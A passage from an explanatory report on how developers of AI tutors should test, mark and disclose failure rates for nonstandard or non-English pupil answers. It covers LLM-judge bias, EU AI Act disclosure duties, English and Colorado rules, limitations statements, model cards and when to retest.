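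Teachers marking the science test should agree more often than teachers deciding whether a whole conversation is free of errors, because checking one judgement of a short answer is easier. But even small disagreements could change the result. If a second teacher thought two of the nine nonstandard failures were acceptable, the tutor's accuracy would rise to 33 out of 40, and the interval for the gap would become −3 to 22 points.

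The developer should have at least two teachers mark each reply independently, with a third settling disagreements, and should report how often the teachers agreed under each condition. If they agree on nearly all the standard answers but often disagree on the nonstandard ones, some of the tutor's apparent weakness may come from ambiguous answers.

### When an LLM marks the tutor

If an LLM marks the replies instead of teachers, it may share the tutor's weakness in the condition being tested. Suppose the tutor rejects "The quickest bits of water on top break loose" as an explanation of evaporation. A judge that also fails to recognise the idea will mark the rejection as correct. If this happened with six of the nine nonstandard failures, the tutor's measured accuracy would be 37 out of 40, or 92.5%, and the gap would disappear.

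Judges do make this kind of mistake. Gupta, Reddig and colleagues used GPT-4 to check algebra answers against correct solutions, and people who reviewed its work found 25 errors. Some arose because the answer was in a different form, such as 2/4 where the solution had 0.5. Newer judges can also be poor at assessing teaching. Naeem and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well tutors responded to mistakes in maths, using the labels "yes", "to some extent" and "no". It chose the same label as human annotators 66% of the time. A small model they trained for the task reached 72%, but tended to answer "yes" where the annotators had chosen "to some extent" or "no".

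The problem is probably worse in languages with little training text. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested how consistently five models judged across 25 languages. The average kappa was about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency.

Developers often don't check whether an LLM judge agrees with people in each language it is used for. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used LLM judges across several languages or in languages with little training text. One built a judge for five languages but compared it with people only in English. Another used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, and treated its preferences as the correct answers. In another study, when human raters disagreed among themselves, GPT-4 tended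 to give higher scores than they did, especially in languages with less training text or a non-Latin script. A judge with that bias would make a tutor look better in Telugu than it is.

An LLM judge can also show a gap that doesn't exist. Arawjo averaged the scores that six LLM judges from six companies gave to 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. On a sample, the judges' agreement with trained human raters was "substantial" by the usual standard, with a kappa of 0.66. The judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between the topics, but the human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference. The judges had scored one topic too high and another slightly too low, and averaging their scores didn't cancel the error.

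A judge's scores can therefore be unsafe to compare even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations of right-or-wrong marking, one biased judge had a kappa of 0.81 but produced false alarms about 37% of the time, instead of 5%.

### Correcting the judge with a few human marks

The remedy Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human marks to estimate the judge's error and subtract it. In its simplest form,

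corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the developer collects 400 nonstandard answers, and an LLM judge rates the tutor's handling of 91% of them as correct. Teachers mark a random 40 and find that the tutor was right on 31 (77.5%), while the judge had counted 37 (92.5%). The judge overestimates the tutor's accuracy by 15 points, so the corrected rate is 91% − 15 points = 76%.

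The interval has to include the uncertainty in that 15-point correction, so the judge's 400 marks are worth much less than 400 human ones. If *r*² is the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the teachers', *n* the number of human marks and *N* the number of answers, then

effective number of human marks = *n* / (1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

If the judge missed six failures and raised no false ones, *r*² is about 0.28, and the 40 human marks plus the judge's 400 are worth about 53 human marks. Arawjo suggests aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if *r*² is below 0.2.

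The correction works only if the human marks are good and come from a random sample of the same condition. Arawjo advises having at least 30 human-marked answers per condition, and none of those answers should have been used to adjust the judge's instructions. His software reports no statistics below 15. When he applied the correction to the 860 essays, the false difference between topics disappeared. Across 300 random samples of human marks, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time, which is its intended false-alarm rate.

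A developer testing Telugu would therefore need about 30 answers marked by Telugu-speaking teachers. NAAIMES likewise advises checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. If the developer can't find such teachers, it doesn't know how well the tutor works in Telugu, even if an LLM has marked many answers.

### Fix, block, warn or declare untested

Once the marks are sound, the developer can fix the tutor, block the use that fails, warn teachers, or declare the condition untested.

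It helps to decide before the test how large a gap would matter. Suppose the developer chooses 5 points. With 160 nonstandard answers, the whole interval of 7 to 22 points would be above that threshold, and the case for a warning would be clear. The actual interval of 1 to 28 points includes gaps too small to matter. But a warning is easy to withdraw, and any harm from waiting falls on pupils, so a provisional warning is reasonable while the developer collects more answers.

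A tutor that fails equally often in every situation has no gap but still needs fixing, so the gap isn't the only thing to look at. Four questions help to decide what to do.

- **How often does the tutor fail under the condition?** For nonstandard answers, the estimate is 22.5%.
- **How much harm does one failure do?** A clumsy hint wastes a minute. Gupta, Reddig and colleagues warn that at worst an LLM tutor's errors lead students to form misconceptions that hold back later learning. Errors that feed into a grade or a choice of teaching group may also follow the pupil for longer than one bad hint.
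- **Would the teacher notice?** A science teacher who reads "quickest bits" beside the tutor's rejection will probably see the mistake. A teacher who sees only "has not understood evaporation" in a weekly summary won't, nor will one who can't read the language of the conversation.
- **How often does the condition occur?** If pupils write 1,000 answers a week and 10% are nonstandard, the tutor will misjudge about 22 of those. If 40% are nonstandard, it will misjudge about 90.

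The table applies this to four results for the science tutor. The spoken answers come from the earlier language test, and the last two rows are new, invented examples.

| Condition | Result | Can the teacher catch it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstandard phrasing, typed | 9 of 40 wrong | Yes, by reading the answer | Warn, and test 120 more answers |
| Telugu and English mixed, spoken | 64 of 200 wrong | Rarely | Block the judging of spoken answers |
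| Correct answer without the textbook term | 18 of 60 wrong, because of a hidden instruction | Yes, but it would take hours | Fix, and test again |
| Polish | 0 of 9 wrong | Unknown | Declare untested |

If the cause of a problem is known and the repair is quick, the developer should fix the tutor before resorting to a warning, which would leave every teacher to deal with the problem. The retest should use new answers, because the developer may have adjusted the tutor until it got the old ones right.

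Blocking makes sense when failures are frequent or harmful and teachers can't catch them. A block should cover as little as possible. Blocking the whole tutor for pupils who speak Telugu would deny them the parts that work, so it's better to stop it from judging their spoken answers and let them type instead. The tutor had a 20% error rate on typed answers that mixed Telugu and English, so those would need a separate decision.

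A warning only makes sense if the teacher can do something about the problem. If the tutor is unreliable when students type answers in nonstandard phrasing, a teacher can read the answers it rejected. But a teacher who speaks no Telugu can't check conversations in Telugu, so telling them to do so only makes them responsible for a check they can't carry out.

The label "untested" covers conditions with too few answers, no qualified markers or an interval too wide to be useful. The tutor made no errors on the nine Polish answers, but the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 70% to 100%. Leaving such a condition blank in the list of known problems would suggest that the developer had checked it and found none.

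The decision can change when the extra 120 answers arrive. If the tutor has judged 124 of all 160 correctly, the warning stays and the developer can give a more useful figure for the gap. If it has judged 144 correctly (90%), the gap falls to 2 points, with an interval of −4 to 8. The larger gap in the first 40 answers would then have been mostly due to bad luck, though a gap of more than 5 points would still be possible.

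## What law and official standards require developers to tell schools

The developer of the hypothetical science tutor has decided to warn schools that the tutor misjudges nonstandard phrasing, including learner English. Another developer might get the same results and not tell schools. From 2 December 2027, a rule in the EU's AI Act will require developers to disclose such a weakness for some tutors, but probably not for most. In England, the government's standards list plenty of information that developers should provide, but not this kind of weakness.

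### What Article 13 requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of its duties apply only to systems that it permits but classes as "high-risk". Article 13 requires these systems to come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The table lists the most relevant parts, with what the science tutor's developer might write for each.

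| The instructions must contain | For the science tutor |
|---|---|
| The intended purpose | Judging short science answers and giving feedback |
| The expected accuracy and how the developer measured it | 215 of 240 judgements correct in testing (89.6%) |
| Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the accuracy | 92% correct on standard English, 77.5% on nonstandard phrasing |
| When appropriate, performance for specific groups who will use the system | A separate figure for English learners |
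| When appropriate, specifications for the input data | Typed answers only, if the pupil mixes Telugu and English |
| Where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret the output | "Not understood" may mean that the tutor misread the wording |
| The measures for human oversight | Teachers can open the pupil's original answer and overrule the tutor |

A developer who reported only the 89.6% expected accuracy would omit a known circumstance that affects it. The duty to disclose such circumstances is not qualified by "when appropriate". So if the tutor is high-risk and the developer knows about its weakness with learner English, Article 13 requires the developer to disclose that weakness.

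The Act is less clear about what a developer must disclose if it never ran the test. The clause on accuracy covers "known and foreseeable" circumstances, while the next clause, on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, covers "known or foreseeable" ones. Because of the "and", a lawyer could argue that a developer doesn't have to disclose a weakness nobody has measured. The obvious reply is that researchers have published enough about how AI marks English learners for any developer to foresee the problem. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of each product, which should make it harder to skip the test. But Article 13 doesn't list the conditions a developer has to test.

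The clause on specific groups seems to cover English learners, but the developer initially decides when a separate figure is "appropriate". Article 13 also doesn't say how finely to divide the results or how many answers each figure must be based on. After the earlier paired test, for example, the developer could have combined the 28% error rate for dialect and informal English with the 60% for learner English into one figure of 44%. That would disclose a weakness, but a school with many English learners would badly underestimate the error rate for those students.

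The July amendments make it harder for developers to argue that data protection law stops them from testing by group. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and lets developers of other AI systems do the same in exceptional cases.

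### From the developer to the teacher

Article 13 requires the developer to inform the deployer, usually a school, but not each teacher. Two other articles cover the people who oversee the system.

Article 14 requires the developer to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

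Article 26 requires the school, as the deployer, to follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works, and choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The school must also tell people when it uses AI in decisions about them, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

Together these articles should get the warning to teachers, though only indirectly. A teacher who doesn't know that the tutor misreads learner English can't oversee it competently, so the school has good reason to pass the information on. But the developer complies with Article 13 even if the head of IT files the instructions and nobody else reads them.

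Because overseers must have "competence", a school with no overseer who can read Telugu would have to find one or stop using the tutor for conversations in Telugu.

### When a tutor counts as high-risk

None of this applies unless the tutor is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, and point 3 covers education. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current wording. The four uses are:

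- deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process"
- assessing what level of education somebody will receive or be able to access
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The second use, point 3(b), seems to describe an AI tutor. The science tutor assesses an answer, classifies the pupil as not having understood evaporation, and chooses the next question accordingly. On a plain reading, it evaluates a learning outcome and uses the result to steer learning.

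The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret point 3(b) more narrowly. It would cover only systems that contribute to a summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, and not those used only for formative assessment, which helps pupils improve as they learn. The Commission says that tutoring systems that give personalised feedback should not count as high-risk, and neither should software that adjusts the difficulty of the work or gives teachers insights into pupils' progress.

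This is how the draft would probably apply to the science tutor. What matters is the use that the developer intends.

| Intended use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Gives hints and feedback while the pupil practises | No |
| Tells the teacher each week which topics a pupil finds hard, to help plan lessons | No |
| Produces a graded report after each unit, which the teacher takes into account in the final grade | Yes, point 3(b) |
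| Proposes marks for a test that counts towards the final grade, with a teacher approving each one | Yes, point 3(b) |
| Assesses whether a pupil should move to a higher-level course | Yes, point 3(c) |

The third row follows one of the Commission's examples, a "personalised learning assistant" that gives pupils feedback and writes a report at the end of each unit. Its work is mostly formative, but it is high-risk because teachers also use the reports when deciding grades. The Commission does not class a learning companion for pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD as high-risk, because its output informs teaching but not grades.

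In the Commission's view, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so a developer can't avoid the high-risk rules just by requiring a teacher to approve each mark, as in the fourth row.

### Is the narrow reading right?

There is a reasonable case for not counting every AI tutoring tool as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A tutor makes hundreds of small judgements, and a pupil or teacher can correct most of them the next day, whereas a wrong exam grade is harder to undo. If every practice quiz counted as high-risk, its developer would have to assess its conformity with the Act, register it in an EU database and keep detailed technical documentation. Some small developers would probably drop useful products.

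But the narrow reading fits awkwardly with the Act's wording, which expressly includes steering the learning process. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. The Commission lists recommending remedial modules among the purposes for which a system may evaluate learning outcomes, but three paragraphs later it excludes adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty to the pupil's performance.

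It also leaves out the pupils whom a warning would help most. Suppose the science tutor does not contribute to grades, and a pupil gives it ten answers a week in nonstandard phrasing. At a 22.5% error rate, the tutor misjudges two or three of them. If it assigns extra practice each time, the pupil could spend much of a term on science they already know. Article 13 would apply to the same weakness if the tutor also produced unit grades.

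The draft guidelines are not final. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft only came out on 19 May, and the consultation on it closed in July. Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission hadn't adopted a final version. The Maltese data protection authority (IDPC), in *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), describes the guidelines as the Commission's interpretation and says that their examples aren't exhaustive and may change. A court could also read point 3(b) more broadly than the draft does.

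### Ways in and out of the high-risk rules

A tutor that falls under point 3 is still exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk because it does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The Commission's example for grading is a calculator that averages marks the teacher has already given.

This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about them. A tutor that builds up a record of each pupil's strengths and weaknesses probably does that. The exemption is therefore unlikely to help a tutor that contributes to grades. (Profiling doesn't make a tutor high-risk if its purpose isn't on the list in the first place.)

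A disclaimer may not help either. Under the draft, a developer can't advertise a tutor as a way to grade pupils and then rule out grading in the terms of use.

Schools can also take on these duties. Data Protection Report explains that a school that uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose can legally become the "provider", the Act's term for the developer. A school that set up a chatbot to mark end-of-year tests could therefore have to state how accurate the chatbot is with learner English, almost certainly without any results from testing the chatbot to base that on.

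### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, partly because the technical standards meant to show developers how to comply were late. A developer who follows one of these "harmonised standards" is legally presumed to have met the requirement it covers.

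The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one harmonised standard was available by late 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as a standard for developers' quality management under Article 17. A developer that follows it is presumed to meet that article's requirements, but not Article 13's requirement to provide instructions.

Even after December 2027, the high-risk rules will not cover a tutor that was already on the market by then unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include tutors for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a new base model is a significant change in design. It should probably count, because replacing the model can change which pupils the tutor misreads.

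Two weaker duties already apply to AI tutors in the EU, whether or not they are classed as high-risk. Since August 2026, users have to be told that they are dealing with an AI system. Developers and deployers also have to support their staff's "AI literacy", though the amended Act says they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Neither duty would require a developer to disclose that its tutor handles learner English poorly, and a school could cover the problem in staff training only if it already knew about it.

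### The Commission's advice to teachers

The Commission also revised its guidelines for educators on AI and data in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*, the guidelines warn about bias, over-reliance and a lack of transparency, and caution that general-purpose AI tools may lack safeguards that schools need. They also include questions for teachers and school leaders on topics such as human oversight, inclusion and accountability.

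The guidelines are for schools and education authorities and aren't binding, so they don't require developers to disclose anything. They could still prompt a school to ask how well a tutor works for English learners.

A school may also be confused about which tutors are high-risk. Digital Watch reports that the guidelines list systems for tracking pupils' progress among those that may be high-risk. But in the draft classification guidelines, the Commission puts software that tracks progress and gives teachers insights outside the high-risk category in point 3(b). Both can be true if tracking counts as high-risk only when it feeds into a grade or a decision about a pupil's level, but a busy head teacher could easily miss that distinction.

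### England's product safety standards

England has no equivalent of Article 13. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. The department first published the standards in January 2025 and updated them on 19 January 2026. They are guidance, not law. They cover a wider range of products than the EU's high-risk rules, including tutors that only give hints.

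Under the standards, developers should state the product's purpose, its subject, and its intended learners, including their age and any special educational needs or disabilities. Developers shouldn't exaggerate what the product can do, and should support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence". They should test it with a "diverse and realistic range of potential users", and test new versions for safety before release. The product should also "consistently perform as intended".

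A developer who followed all this might well discover the weakness with learner English, since a realistic range of users in English schools includes pupils who are still learning English. But the department doesn't ask developers to publish failure rates for different conditions or groups. It also doesn't list pupils' first language among the details developers should give about the intended learners.

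The standard on evidence comes closest to requiring disclosure. If the science tutor's developer advertised it as suitable for English learners, the developer would need transparent evidence for that claim, and the test results would contradict it. A developer who advertised only "a science tutor for Year 9" could avoid having to provide that evidence. The standard on consistent performance might also help, because a tutor that rejects correct answers isn't working as intended. However, a developer could say that 89.6% accuracy is consistent enough, and the standards set no threshold.

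Although the department doesn't ask for failure rates, it wants products to give teachers data on how often pupils ask the AI to do their thinking for them and how long each pupil uses it. It also wants developers to publish a protocol for mental health crises and a plan for monitoring the product's effects on child development. It could add failure rates by condition to these requests without changing its approach.

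The standards cover languages and spelling only for blocking harmful content. Filters should detect prohibited material in multiple languages and despite common misspellings. No matching standard covers whether a tutor can recognise correct science in a misspelt answer.

Terms like "sufficient testing" have no settled meaning in practice. The department is working with researchers to collect examples of how the standards might apply, according to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*. One example could be a paired test with English learners' answers.

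Schools in England have a separate reason to ask suppliers for results on English learners, even though the standards don't require suppliers to publish them. The Public Sector Equality Duty requires schools to consider the need to eliminate discrimination when they make decisions, and the department says that testing with diverse users could help them comply.

### A more explicit rule from Colorado

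In the US, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, came closer to naming the problem. It required developers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers documentation of known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which the bill expressly defined to include unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of limited English proficiency.

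A developer whose tutor was covered by the bill would have found it hard to leave out learner English. But the bill covered only systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions, such as those about enrolment or an educational opportunity. A tutor that only helped pupils practise would probably have fallen outside the bill, much as it would under the Commission's draft.

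Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's 2024 AI law from February to June 2026, amid pressure to rewrite it. The 2024 text may not match what the state requires now, so it's safer for a school there to check the current law.

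## Writing the limitations statement and keeping it current

The science tutor's developer now has to write the warning about nonstandard phrasing. The easiest version to write is "The tutor may occasionally misunderstand pupils' answers", but that is hardly more useful to a teacher than the general warning that AI can make mistakes.

A limitations statement replaces this disclaimer with a separate entry for each situation where the tutor does badly. Here is the same warning written as a full entry.

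| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Typed answers in dialect, informal English, learner English or unusual wording, such as "Particle on surface is having enough energy, so it is going out to air" |
| Task affected | Judging whether a short science answer is correct |
| What the failure looks like | The tutor usually rejects a correct answer and explains the topic again. The weekly summary then shows "not understood" |
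| Failure rate | The tutor misjudges about 22 in 100 of these answers, compared with 8 in 100 in standard English |
| Number of cases | 9 wrong out of 40, compared with 16 out of 200 |
| Product and model version | Science tutor 2.1, followed by the exact version of the base model |
| Test date | 14 September 2026 |
| Recommended action | Read the pupil's own answer before acting on "not understood" |

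The failure rates are 100% minus the test's accuracy figures, 77.5% and 92%. Suppose the tutor rejected correct science in eight of the nine failures. That's why the entry directs teachers to the answers behind "not understood". If the tutor had mostly accepted wrong answers, teachers who followed this advice would find few of its errors, and they would need to read some of the accepted answers instead.

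The other fields prevent particular misunderstandings. If the entry doesn't name the task, a teacher might also stop trusting the tutor's explanations, which this test didn't cover. If it omits the number of cases, 22 in 100 might seem as reliable as a result from thousands of answers. With only 40 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 38 in 100. Without the version and date, a teacher can't tell whether the entry still applies to the tutor their class is using.

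### Wording an entry

The condition should describe the text rather than the pupil. "English learners" would include many pupils who write short answers in standard English and miss some lifelong English speakers who write in dialect. A teacher can immediately recognise a sentence like the one in the entry. If a school or a regulator wants figures by pupil group, the developer can put them in the full data.

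The entry also needs the example sentence, because "nonstandard phrasing" is a tester's term that a teacher could reasonably take to mean slang or bad spelling.

The failure rate should be given as a count out of 100, next to the rate it is being compared with. Readers have to subtract to get the failure rate from "77.5% accurate." Counts out of 10 are easier to picture and work well for rates like 6 in 10 and 1 in 10, but here they would round 22.5 and 8 in 100 to 2 and 1 in 10, making a nearly threefold difference look twofold. "Nearly three times as many errors" is worse on its own, because it could also describe 3 errors in 1,000 against 1 in 1,000.

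### The one-page version

A teacher won't read eight fields for every condition, so the developer should also offer a one-page summary. The science tutor's page might contain this table.

| Situation | What the tests found | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested and weak** | | |
| Typed answers in dialect, informal or learner English, or unusual wording | Misjudges about 22 in 100, compared with 8 in 100 in standard English | Read the pupil's answer before acting on "not understood" |
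| Typed answers that mix Telugu and English | Misjudges 20 in 100, compared with 5 in 100 in English (version 2.0, retest due) | Ask someone who reads Telugu to look at the answer |
| **Switched off** | | |
| Judging spoken answers that mix Telugu and English | Misjudged 32 in 100 | Let the pupil type, and check as above |
| **Not tested** | | |
| Polish | Only 9 answers, too few to tell | Don't rely on the tutor's judgement alone |
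| Handwritten answers | No test | Don't rely on the tutor's judgement alone |

The two comparison rates differ (8 in 100 and 5 in 100) because they come from different tests of different versions. Using a single "normal" rate at the top of the page would make one of the two gaps wrong.

"Not tested" entries need their own part of the table, separate from weak results. A teacher can use a weak result to learn what kind of mistake to look for, but nobody knows how the tutor performs in a condition that hasn't been tested.

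The statement should list the most frequent and harmful failures first and leave the rest to the full data, though how many to list is a matter of judgement. The full data should include separate results for dialect, learner English and unusual explanations, confidence intervals, how often the teachers who marked the replies agreed, and where the answers came from. An online version could let a school select its own languages. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), earlier research found that interactive documentation helped people understand a model's behaviour better.

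### What engineers' model cards leave out

The limitations statement comes from the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in 2019) proposed that anyone who releases a machine learning model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. The card has nine sections: details of the model, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results section should report results by group and condition, with confidence intervals where possible.

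One of their two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program classified someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also lists factors, such as skin type and lighting, that might affect the program but that the researchers couldn't test with their data. The "not tested" part of the science tutor's page serves the same purpose.

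A teacher would get little from a card like this. It reports a "false discovery rate", and its suggested remedy for older men is to train the program further on pictures of them, which a teacher can't do. A card for a base model also leaves out the tutor's hidden instructions, course materials and settings, which can cause other failures. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model would all read the cards, but they left the study of how different readers understand them to later research.

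*Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys ICT, a college in the Netherlands, uses adapted model cards to help students weigh cost, privacy and capability when they choose a model. These cards are closer to what a school needs, although choosing a model is different from deciding whether to believe a particular judgement about a pupil.

Many engineers' cards don't describe limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In late 2022, 74.3% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. The evaluation results were mostly averages over a whole test set. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards had a limitations section, and about 89% of those sections included a disclaimer,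 such as "not intended for production".

More recently, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found content about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. This is weak evidence of progress, because the sample was small and limited to popular cards, and a keyword search can't show whether the content is useful. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, examined ten cards, along with guidelines and earlier studies, and concluded that developers mostly describe capability and reliability and overlook fairness, which a breakdown by wording or language would cover.

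### What developers publish now

Khan Academy names some conditions in which its tutor Khanmigo is less reliable, and Anthropic names languages for its base models. OpenAI gives only a general caution for ChatGPT's study mode, as does Oak National Academy for its lesson-planning assistant.

Khan Academy's *Which languages can I use for Khanmigo and free teacher tools?* lists 43 languages and regional varieties. Khan Academy has "fully quality-tested" only English, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese, and puts an asterisk beside the others in the settings menu. The asterisk is a good idea because teachers see it when they choose a language. But the page gives no failure rates and mentions only "occasional translation or formatting issues". A teacher of Czech speakers can't tell from this whether to expect odd formatting or a tutor that gives away answers, as some models did in Czech in the study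 by Gupta and colleagues.

Khan Academy's *Which languages can you use for Khanmigo activities?* is more useful on speech. Khanmigo can transcribe speech only in English, whatever language the user has selected, so a teacher knows not to ask a pupil to speak to it in Spanish. In its account of responsible AI development, Khan Academy also explains that it limits daily use because long sessions are more likely to lead to poor AI behaviour, but it doesn't define "long". Its other warnings are general. The AI can make factual and mathematical errors, and Khan Academy advises users to check its replies.

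Khan Academy has also described weaknesses after working on them. In *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, Kristen DiCerbo reports that staff who reviewed conversations by hand found that Khanmigo sometimes struggled to interpret graphics and had trouble coaching pupils on exercises with graphs and number lines. Khan Academy then gave the model written descriptions of the graphics. It also built a dashboard to track maths error rates, but DiCerbo doesn't publish the rates. The warning about graphs would have been most useful to teachers earlier, when the problem was at its worst.

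Anthropic's *Multilingual support* has the most detailed figures. Its table for developers lists each current Claude model's scores in different languages on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 42 languages, as percentages of the model's English score. In an Anthropic table from before the latest models, Yoruba scores ranged from 52.7% to 80.3% of the English score, depending on the model. A developer who chose a model for Yoruba speakers without checking that table could have picked one that scored only about half as high in Yoruba as in English.

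These percentages are easy to misread, though. A model that scores 90% in English and 80% of that in Yoruba answers 72% of the Yoruba questions correctly and gets 28 in 100 wrong, compared with 10 in English. The test also measures knowledge rather than teaching ability. Anthropic rightly tells developers to test the languages they need, but a school depends on its supplier to have done so.

OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* warns that study mode can make mistakes and that users should double-check important information, "especially for homework, exams" and other high-stakes topics. Because study mode is for homework and exams, this amounts to advice to check everything. When OpenAI introduced study mode, it said the feature ran on custom instructions, which let the company make improvements quickly but led to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". This explains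 why the mistakes occur but doesn't help a teacher predict them.

Oak's assistant, Aila, plans lessons for teachers and doesn't tutor pupils. Urquhart (2026), in *Choosing AI for your school?*, acknowledges that accuracy is teachers' main concern and that non-specialists may not notice errors. The post describes how Oak designed Aila to keep teachers in control but doesn't name any subject or task where Aila makes more errors.

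None of these pages is nearly as specific as the science tutor's entry. Common Sense Media, an outside reviewer, was more specific than most of them when it warned that Khanmigo was more likely to make mistakes in arithmetic with large numbers than with small ones. Khan Academy has since built a calculator into Khanmigo and kept working on its maths, so a teacher who finds that warning today has to work out whether it is still true.

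### Why a statement goes out of date

A limitations statement describes one version of a tutor, and each version is soon replaced. The original paper on model cards includes a sample card for a program that rates how toxic online comments are. The program's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card for the first would have misled anyone using the fifth.

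**The base model changes.** Khan Academy's *Why We’re Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring* reports that parts of Khanmigo had just moved to GPT-4 Turbo and that its developers were starting to test GPT-4o. By DiCerbo's update, maths tutoring had moved to GPT-4o. A new model usually does better on average, but it can do worse under a particular condition.

**The instructions change.** *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared two tutors on a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Both used GPT-4, but one had extra instructions to identify the student's misconception from a list before replying. Based on an LLM's labelling of the replies, the tutor without these instructions revealed the answer in about 6% of its replies, and the tutor with them did so in 0.4%. Students also acted on more of the feedback from the tutor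 with the extra instructions. The tutors ran a year apart with different students, which might explain some of the difference in students' behaviour, but the difference in revealed answers is hard to explain by anything except the instructions.

A small change to the tutor can make a limitations statement out of date. Khan Academy tested a version of Khanmigo in which the component that checks the maths looked only at the work the pupil had done so far, instead of also working out the remaining steps. Khanmigo then gave away the answer half as often. If the statement had included the earlier rate, that figure would have been twice the true one as soon as the change went live.

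**The course materials change.** DiCerbo reports that Khanmigo was more accurate when it had human-written exercises, hints and solutions. If a developer adds a unit on electricity without such material, the tutor may be less reliable on that unit than it was on evaporation.

**The pupils change.** In the science tutor's earlier paired test, the error rate was 28% for answers in dialect or informal English and 60% for answers in learner English. In a school where three-quarters of the nonstandard answers are in dialect or informal English and the rest are in learner English, the error rate on nonstandard answers would be 36%. If new pupils arrive and learner English now makes up three-quarters, the rate would rise to 52% with no change to the software.

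Developers don't always know when their tutor has changed. Syed (2026) warns in *TEAS* that an update to a base model can alter a tutor's explanations or grading criteria without documentation. Syed runs an education technology company and is proposing his own standard, so he benefits if the problem seems serious. A developer can reduce this risk by asking the AI lab for a fixed version of the model, where the lab offers one, and by regularly running a short test to catch unannounced changes.

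### When to retest

Retesting everything after every change would be impractical. Khan Academy ran about 20 substantial product tests on Khanmigo between October 2025 and April 2026. The developer of the science tutor could decide in advance what to do after each kind of change.

| What happens | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New base model, or a new version of it | Every condition on the page |
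| New hidden instructions or teacher settings | Every condition on the page |
| New speech software | Spoken answers in each language |
| New course materials | Answers on the new topics, in standard and nonstandard phrasing |
| A new school whose pupils use an untested language or dialect | That language or dialect |
| Several teachers report the same failure | That failure, on new answers |
| No known change for six months | The fixed test set |

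The fixed test set is a collection of answers that the developer runs unchanged on each new version. If the test set changes along with the tutor, nobody can tell which change caused a difference in the results. Anthropic's language table has this problem because Anthropic switched from a test professionally translated into 14 languages to the 42-language test. The new table covers more languages, but a developer can't directly compare its scores with those in the old table.

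The developer should compare versions answer by answer as well as by overall failure rate. Suppose a new version of the science tutor misjudges 9 of the 40 nonstandard answers, as the old one did, but five of the errors are now wrong answers that it accepts. The failure rate is the same, but teachers who read only the answers behind "not understood" results would miss more than half of the errors, so the entry needs a different recommended action.

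The developer shouldn't use the fixed set to improve the tutor, and still needs new answers to confirm a repair.

Khan Academy monitors maths errors during every product test, even when the aim is only to make Khanmigo faster, and blocks changes that make its safeguard measures worse. That's a good habit, but an overall failure rate can miss a problem that affects few conversations. If 1% of conversations are in Telugu and the failure rate in Telugu doubles from 20% to 40%, the overall rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. The developer therefore needs to set a separate limit on the failure rate for each condition in the limitations statement.

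### Teacher reports and the change log

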